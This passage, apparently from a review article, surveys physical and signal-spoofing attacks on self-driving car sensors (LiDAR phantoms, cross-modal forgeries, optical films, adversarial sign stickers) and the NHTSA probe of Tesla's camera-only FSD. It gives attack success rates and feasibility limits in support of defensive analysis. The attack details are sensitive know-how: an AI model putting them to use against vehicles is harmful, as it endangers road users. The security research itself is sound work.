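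How far the attacker can move the object depends on how the system compares the data. The table shows a simplified case with a real car 30 metres straight ahead. The software projects the false car's whole box into the image and compares it with the camera's box. The last column gives the disparity that a car at each distance should produce between two cameras 0.3 metres apart, each with a focal length of 1,200 pixels.

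| Distance of the LiDAR object | Overlap with the camera's box | Expected stereo disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m (real car) | 1.00 | 12.0 pixels |
| 27 m | 0.81 | 13.3 pixels |
| 24 m | 0.64 | 15.0 pixels |
| 21 m | 0.49 | 17.1 pixels |
| 15 m | 0.25 | 24.0 pixels |

If the system requires an overlap of 0.5, the attacker can move the car almost 9 metres closer. This limit doesn't apply to some fusion designs, which use the camera's box only to select LiDAR points for further processing and never compare the size of the result with the image.

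A stereo camera provides the missing distance measurement. The real car would have a disparity of 12 pixels, and the false one at 21 metres should have 17. Stereo software can normally measure that difference. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) suggests adding 3D optical sensing of this kind or sharing data with nearby cars. Another car sees the scene from a different angle, so points that line up for one car won't line up for the other. Radar could also help, because it measures distance directly.

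### One object, or two forged signals

An attacker can also try to corrupt the camera and LiDAR data together. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues did this with a single object, in an attack called MSF-ADV. They adjusted the object's shape on a computer until the fusion system no longer detected it from either sensor's data. Changing a surface changes both how it reflects light into the camera and where the laser points land, so one shape can corrupt both sensors' data.

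The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on recorded driving data. The researchers also 3D-printed objects and captured them with a real camera and LiDAR, but the collisions they reported took place in simulation. Although the attack alters the scene and leaves both sensors working correctly, it shows why agreement between sensors does not prove that the model is right. Khan and colleagues describe later work, from 2024, in which a physical object interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at once.

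Two studies from April 2026 instead combined forged signals, both in simulation. In their review, Khan and colleagues inserted a picture of a pedestrian into one KITTI image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR scan. The model gave the phantom pedestrian a confidence of 0.74 and a real car in the same scene 0.43. This result shows that the error can happen, but one scene is not enough to estimate how often.

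In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) repeated the experiment in 400 scenes, placing phantoms 20 to 40 metres ahead. They counted an attempt as successful if the model detected an object of the right class at the intended location with a confidence above 0.5.

| Phantom | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Mean confidence when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
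| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Both | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan describe the confidence scores as alarmingly high. That description fits the vehicles better than the pedestrians, whose mean score is barely above the minimum for a success. Half of the successful pedestrian phantoms scored 0.56 or less, so a slightly higher threshold would have rejected many of them.

A larger problem is that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coordination. Khan and Hasan report no results for the false points alone, the picture alone, or the two in different places. PointPillars, the detector at the end of their system, normally uses only LiDAR data, so the points may have produced most of the effect. The phantoms were also copies of real KITTI objects, much like the pasted objects used to train many detectors. The result is reasonable evidence that the system accepts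 copied objects, but weak evidence that it accepts them because the sensors agree.

Producing both signals on a real road would be much harder. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the camera's infrared filter, saturation and LiDAR pulse timing are obstacles. The two false signals must also line up. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, an aiming error of 1 degree shifts the image by 21 pixels, more than the width of a pedestrian 30 metres away. According to *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), earlier laser attacks on cameras needed constant adjustment, which made them difficult to use in real time.

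An attacker who needs both attacks to work also succeeds less often. If each attack works in 80% of frames, independently of the other, both work in 64%. The chance of success in five consecutive frames falls from 33% for one attack to 11% for both. A tracker could fill in some of the frames where an attack fails, so the defender's real advantage may be smaller.

### A film over both optical sensors

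An attacker who can touch the car can use a simpler method, which is to cover its optical sensors with a film that bends incoming light by a fixed angle. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed this attack in a paper that won the best paper award at VehicleSec 2026. According to USENIX's summary, they tested it in simulation, in a laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that the attack requires physical contact, but that both sensors are accessible from outside the car.

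A shift of 20 degrees seriously disrupted camera-based lane detection and LiDAR-based estimates of the vehicle's own movement. The researchers warn that this could send the vehicle into the opposite lane. Detection confidence barely changed, even though a 20-degree shift makes an object 30 metres away appear about 10 metres to the side of its true position.

If the film shifts both sensors' views by the same angle, their data will still match. Detecting the error requires a measurement that doesn't depend on light passing through the film. For example, when the car drives straight ahead, the shifted scene appears to move sideways at about a third of the car's speed, while the wheels and motion sensors record no sideways movement. Calipari and colleagues propose looking for physical traces of the film in the sensor data and checking whether the scene makes sense.

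### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The film is an example of a common cause, a single event that disables several supposedly independent sensors. Suppose that each of two sensors fails with probability p = 0.001 on a given drive. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability p², or one in a million. Now suppose that a share β of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that disables every sensor. For n sensors, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

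P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With two sensors and β = 10%, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the result calculated by assuming the sensors are independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two sensors fail | All three of three sensors fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

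If 10% of a sensor's failures come from a cause that also disables the others, adding a third sensor makes almost no difference. Reducing that share to 1% makes a two-sensor system about nine times safer. An engineer who can make only one improvement should therefore usually separate the existing sensors better rather than add another. The 10% figure is illustrative, and the true share would depend on the car and its surroundings.

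Weather is an obvious reason for several sensors to fail at once, but a shared power supply, clock or calibration file can also cause this and is easier to overlook. If the system uses a wrong calibration to line up the sensors, every comparison between them will be wrong in the same way. Voting rules are also vulnerable to shared causes, since a majority of sensors can fail together.

The formula applies to accidental failures. An attacker can choose the shared cause, so a low value of β in ordinary driving doesn't protect against someone who covers both sensors. Protection against an attacker depends on whether disturbing one sensor also helps to disturb the other. Radar and cameras measure different kinds of wave, so an attacker would normally need a different method for each.

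Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, also at VehicleSec, applied this idea to traffic maps. Fake phones can make a navigation service show a traffic jam that doesn't exist, so the researchers compared satellite-based traffic data with images from more than 200 street cameras in Manhattan. The comparison detected 91.5% of moderate simulated attacks and about 99% of stronger ones. To avoid detection, an attacker would also have to falsify the camera images, which requires access to different equipment.

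### What to do after an alarm

Discarding a suspect channel works only if the system identifies the right one. An attacker could dazzle the camera until the system ignores it, then inject a phantom object into the LiDAR data, which the system could no longer check against the camera. False alarms also make the system discard good data. SHIELD, a system for drone swarms presented at VehicleSec, isolates drones that behave inconsistently. In simulation, it detected more than 80% of compromised drones, with a false-positive rate of up to 15%. At that rate, it could isolate nearly five drones in a healthy swarm of 32.

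Ignoring a suspected phantom is also riskier than it first appears. Let q be the probability that an obstacle is false, C_hit the cost of hitting a real one and C_stop the cost of stopping unnecessarily. Braking is the better choice as long as

(1 − q) × C_hit > q × C_stop

If a collision is 1,000 times worse than an unnecessary stop, the car should brake until it is more than 99.9% certain that the obstacle is a phantom. Suppose that one reported obstacle in 10,000 is a phantom, and that each frame without a camera detection multiplies the odds of a phantom by 20. After three such frames, the probability of a phantom is still only about 44%. Reaching 99.9% would take six frames, assuming the camera's errors are independent from frame to frame. At 10 frames a second, that is 0.6 seconds, in which a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 10 metres.

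Slowing down helps when the system can't identify the faulty channel. A car that can stop from 60 km/h in about 28 metres can stop from 30 km/h in 9 metres, so at the lower speed it can rely on a sensor that works only at short range. But slowing gently from 60 to 30 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 52 metres, so the alarm has to come well before the car reaches the obstacle.

MIRAGE, presented by Ka, Yeke and colleagues at VehicleSec, detects false emergency-braking warnings that one car sends to others by radio. In simulation, it detected 88.3% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. It also uses a model of normal car-following to limit how hard the receiving car brakes, even when it misses an attack. This reduced average braking severity by 75%.

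Even a false-positive rate of 0.9% can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the rates apply to each warning and 100 of 100,000 warnings are fake. The detector flags 88 of the fakes but also about 900 genuine warnings, so roughly nine in ten alarms are false. A car that ignored every flagged warning would ignore hundreds of real emergencies.

Attackers can also trigger false alarms deliberately. If a car stops whenever its camera and LiDAR disagree, an attacker can stop it with a crude phantom that the fusion model would have rejected. The same device could stop one car after another, and a sudden stop in fast traffic can cause a rear-end collision. Repeated false alarms could also lead operators to raise the alarm threshold or switch the check off, much as pilots may stop trusting ground-proximity warnings.

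According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton said that no validated software existed for judging whether LiDAR and stereo camera data agree, or for deciding what to do when they don't. A graded response seems the most defensible for now. The car would slow down and leave more space after weak evidence of an obstacle, and brake hard only when the obstacle is close and probably real. An attacker could still cause delays, but would find it harder to force an emergency stop with a crude signal.

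## Effects on whole vehicles, and the dispute over camera-only driving

Slowing down on weak evidence works only if the software that uses the detector's output handles uncertain detections sensibly. Engineers designed most of that software for the brief, random errors of a healthy sensor, but an attack or a long stretch of fog produces errors that persist.

### How long an error has to last

A tracker tries to match each new detection to an object it already follows. If an object goes undetected, the tracker keeps following it for a few frames at an estimated position. If a detection matches nothing, the tracker waits for more detections before it reports a new object.

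Suppose a simple tracker tolerates K missed frames and reports a new object at its Mth detection in a row. If the detector misses a real car for L frames, and L is greater than K, the car disappears from the tracker's output for

L − K + M − 1 frames

With K and M both equal to 3, a loss of three frames has no effect, but a loss of four frames hides the car for three, and a loss of eight hides it for seven. A phantom that lasts L frames, with L at least M, stays in the output for

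L − M + 1 + K frames

The tracker filters out errors that last fewer frames than its limit and can prolong those that last longer. A phantom object detected for two frames never appears in its output, while one detected for three frames appears for four. An unreliable attack therefore has more difficulty hiding a real object than adding a false one. If an attack hides a car in 90% of frames, independently of each other, it hides the car throughout any given run of four frames 66% of the time. At 50% per frame, that falls to 6%.

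An error can also break an object's track without hiding the object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, whose 2025 survey traced errors through the whole driving system, showed this on recorded nuScenes data by changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track and, after half a second, discarded the old one with its history. The new track was too short for the prediction module, so the system had no forecast for a car that the detector was still reporting. In a second demonstration, a one-second delay in the LiDAR data made a fusion detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In a third, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position made the system wrongly predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

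Real driving software also contains steps that research systems often omit. Baidu's Apollo smooths each object's path before predicting it and makes no prediction for an object that is barely moving. It uses its neural predictor only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore work on the predictor in the laboratory but have no effect on Apollo.

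The survey leaves out systems in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Tesla has adopted that design, so an account based on separate tracking and planning steps may not fit its recent cars.

### Braking and cruise control in simulation

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated how two simple controllers respond to lasting errors. The emergency brake calculates the time to collision,

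T = d / v

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and v the speed at which the gap is closing. It brakes hard when T falls below 1.2 seconds. The other controller, adaptive cruise control, keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car ahead.

A small delay matters because the threshold leaves little room. If the gap closes at 10 metres per second, the brake acts when the cars are 12 metres apart. Braking at 6 metres per second squared stops the gap from closing after 8.3 metres, which leaves 3.7 metres. If the brake acts 0.6 seconds late, the gap has already shrunk by another 6 metres, and the cars collide at about 5 metres per second.

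Ganiuly and colleagues found an average delay of 0.6 seconds on the highway when the car ahead vanished from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as new and restarted its assessment. The table gives the main results and the effect of a safeguard matched to each error.

| Error in the detector's output | Result | With a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
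| Car ahead disappears (highway) | Collision in 27.3% of runs | 9.4% if the car slows when detections become unstable |
| Phantom obstacle (highway) | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs | 63.7% fewer false stops if braking requires three frames of evidence |
| Distance overestimated by 20% (highway) | Braking 0.5 seconds late on average | No separate result |
| Object flickers from frame to frame | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs | Eliminated in 78.5% of affected runs by limiting how fast braking can change |

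Slowing down looks like the most useful safeguard, since it cut collisions by about two-thirds and lengthened journeys by 6.8%. The three-frame rule is easier to defeat, because it removes only phantoms that last one or two frames, and an attacker can get past it by sustaining one for a third. Nearly three-quarters of the phantoms that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, which is three frames for a LiDAR with 10 scans a second. A car moving at 30 metres per second also travels another 6 metres while it waits two more scans to confirm a real obstacle.

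The percentages are best read as illustrations. Ganiuly and colleagues altered the detector's output directly, so the study does not show that a physical attack could produce these errors on a highway. Its baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. Without injected errors, the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds, yet the emergency brake, which has a threshold of 1.2 seconds, acted in 6.1% of runs. That is possible only if the controller's estimate differed from the true value or something else triggered the brake. The finding that a lost track delays braking doesn't depend on the exact rates.

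### Attacks on production cars

Researchers have tested few complete production cars, and most of the evidence concerns traffic signs. The sign tests alter the scene rather than the sensor's signal, but they show how well attacks that fool a detector work on a finished car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system, using altered signs that consistently fooled one car in real driving.

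Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced three published methods that use stickers to hide a sign from detectors. The software in the cars is secret, so they computed each pattern on two openly available detectors. They then drove each car past stop signs or 25 mph signs, depending on what it could recognise. They tested 30 combinations, with three runs each.

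Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patterns transferred to an unfamiliar model. Both successes involved the same car and the stop sign. The method with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars. The two methods that worked had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, so laboratory scores did not predict which attacks would succeed on the road.

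Part of the explanation may be that many cars remember signs. The researchers showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign as if it were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the detector could recognise it, whereas a fake sign needs only one moment. If pᵢ is the chance of success at moment i, and the moments are independent,

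P(hide) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(fake) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall only 35% of the time. A fake sign that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks this way, the success rates of some fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

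However, memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that failed had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably mattered at least as much. The test speed of 5 mph also favoured the cars. A car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at that speed but 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so in normal traffic it would have fewer chances to recognise the sign.

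Similarly, a car that keeps a detected pedestrian in memory can withstand a short attack that hides the pedestrian from a sensor, but it may also keep a phantom object in memory after the forged signal stops. Nobody has run a comparable test of LiDAR or radar attacks across several production cars.

There also seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately forging or jamming the camera, radar or LiDAR signals of another person's car on a public road. In the experiments, including the LiDAR attacks at 60 km/h, researchers attacked their own test vehicles. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a car could log a forged echo as an ordinary detection. People have interfered with automated cars by simpler means. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

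### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The best field evidence on losing one sensor channel comes from natural conditions. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. To compensate for the cameras' limits, Tesla added a "degradation detection" system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

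The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of this system in October 2024 after four crash reports. By the time it published its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, including one that killed a person on 28 November 2023. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

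Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused it to under-report crashes, so nine is probably a minimum.

On the same day, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall. NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the first phase. This figure counts cars with FSD, whether or not they are known to have failed. The agency also plans to examine six more recent incidents.

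In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks about updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards. It also requests test results for direct photon counting, a method that Tesla says eliminates the effect of glare.

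Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as still under way. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or were redaction requests, so outsiders can check little of the evidence.

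The investigation is strong evidence that a system with one type of sensor can fail to detect that the sensor has become unreliable. It is weaker evidence that radar would have prevented the crashes, since the agency has not published a reconstruction with radar data. The human supervisor was also a poor backup in these conditions. Drivers and cameras both depend on visible light, so glare or fog can impair both at once (a common-cause failure). NHTSA also wrote in its letter that the drivers may not have known that FSD was performing poorly or that they had to intervene.

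Braking for no reason, the opposite error, has appeared less dangerous on the road. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed that case, also on 2 July, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This fits the view that missing an obstacle usually does more harm than stopping unnecessarily, although the sudden braking had several possible causes besides the sensors.

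### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network, so cameras and an artificial one should be enough. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). In August 2025 he claimed that radar and LiDAR reduce safety, because a car has no clear way to choose between sensors that disagree.

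A simple calculation shows when an extra sensor does harm. Suppose a camera and a radar estimate the same distance with independent random errors of σ_c and σ_r. If the system gives the camera a weight w and the radar 1 − w, the combined error is

σ = √(w²σ_c² + (1 − w)²σ_r²)

Suppose the camera's error is 1 metre and the radar's is 2 metres. With equal weights, the combined error is 1.12 metres, which is worse than the camera alone, as Musk describes. With the best weights, 0.8 for the camera and 0.2 for the radar, it is 0.89 metres. By this formula, adding a second sensor makes the estimate worse only if the sensors are badly weighted.

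But choosing the weights well requires knowing how accurate each sensor is at that moment. If fog raises the camera's error to 5 metres and the weights stay the same, the combined error is 4 metres. If the system gives more weight to the radar, the combined error is 1.9 metres. Most of the benefit of radar in fog therefore depends on recognising that the camera has degraded, which Tesla's system failed to do in the nine crashes.

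The formula also assumes that errors are random. Older car radars measure height poorly, so a bridge over the road can look like a stopped vehicle every time the car approaches it, and averaging doesn't remove an error that repeats. If the camera is more reliable in such cases, a system that often brakes for the radar's mistakes might be safer without the radar. The measurements of fusion models also give Musk's argument some support, since a corrupted channel can reduce a model's accuracy even when its other channels are intact.

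Cameras have other advantages. They cost less than LiDAR and don't interfere with each other as radars do. A car with only one type of sensor needs no calibration between types, and every sensor a car relies on gives an attacker another target.

### The case for several kinds of sensor

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras, LiDAR and radar with overlapping views. It argues that these sensors fail in different conditions. LiDAR still works in darkness, for example, and radar still works in fog. Waymo needs this backup more than Tesla's supervised system does, because its taxis have nobody in the driver's seat to take over when a camera fails.

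Disagreement between sensors is also a warning, and the car can slow down before determining which one is right. A camera-only car lacks this warning and must assess the quality of its images from the images alone. Musk's question about which sensor to trust when they disagree is a real design problem, but removing one sensor only hides the disagreement. He also said conflicting sensors were why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025.

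The argument for more sensors is sometimes overstated too, because a second sensor protects a car only in conditions where that sensor still works. Jalopnik writes that the conditions that impair Tesla's cameras have little effect on radar or LiDAR. That is roughly right for radar, but thick fog also shortens LiDAR's range. Radar has a separate limit, since pedestrians return only faint echoes.

The evidence about interference favours using several kinds of sensor. In the BEVFusion test, a soiled lens did far less harm to the fused detector than to the camera-only one. Musk's objection applies to poor fusion, which engineers can improve. Software can't restore saturated pixels, though better cameras and exposure control can make them rarer. Whether the benefit of extra sensors justifies their cost depends on how often such interference occurs.

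### What crash data can decide

Crash data can show whether one company's cars crash less than human drivers in similar conditions, given enough miles. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. If deaths occur independently at rate r per mile, showing with 95% confidence that a system is below that rate takes at least

3 / r = 250 million miles

without a single death. Injuries are more common, so they give an answer sooner. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than its benchmark for human drivers.

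Such results don't isolate the effect of the sensors. Waymo's cars also differ from Tesla's in their maps, software, service areas and lack of a supervising driver. With FSD, the driver prevents some crashes that the system would have caused, so the crash rate reflects the driver and the system together. An overall rate can also hide differences in the conditions that matter most. Suppose a car with radar crashes at the same rate in all weather, and a camera-only car matches it except in poor visibility, where it crashes three times as often. If 1% of miles have poor visibility, the camera-only car's overall rate is only 2% higher.

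The nine Tesla crashes can't provide a rate either, because the public documents don't give the miles driven with FSD in fog or glare. In a post quoted in NHTSA's letter, Tesla says its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 75 billion miles a year, but it includes miles driven without FSD. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would help, but the mileage would still need to be split by visibility.

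A fairer test would compare similar cars from one manufacturer with and without radar. Tesla's change in 2021 comes close, but the software changed along with the hardware. NHTSA has asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change. Running the same recorded drives with and without the radar data would separate the two effects, but nobody outside Tesla has the recordings.

Single crashes are even weaker evidence. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

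### Regulations and standards

Three documents cover most of the ground, and each covers a different part of the problem.

| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | A system for managing cybersecurity, a risk assessment for each vehicle type, and measures against attacks | No specific test or pass mark for forged LiDAR, radar or camera signals |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Analysis and testing of conditions, such as glare or fog, in which a system becomes unsafe without any component being broken | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
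| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Evidence that errors by AI components, including errors due to training data, don't create unreasonable risk | No required set of sensors and no standard jamming or spoofing test |

UN Regulation 155 is the only one of the three that is law in the countries that have adopted it. It has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. Its annex of example threats includes forged satellite-navigation messages and a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that it must also consider a laser aimed at a LiDAR, but the manufacturer and the approval authority decide how detailed that analysis must be.

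The two ISO documents are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them. ISO 21448 fits the Tesla crashes well, since the cameras apparently worked as designed in conditions that the system handled badly. It would also fit accidental interference from another car's radar. The boundary between the two documents is awkward when an attack has the same effect as a natural condition. Low sun in a camera falls under ISO 21448, but deliberately aiming a lamp at the same camera is a security matter, even if the detector receives nearly identical images.

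The United States does not apply UN Regulation 155. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can investigate and order a recall if a defect appears. A US rule will require automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles from 2029, but it sets performance tests and doesn't prescribe the type of sensor. All of these rules allow a manufacturer to rely on cameras alone, and none specifies how long a car must keep driving safely after one of its sensors starts delivering false data.
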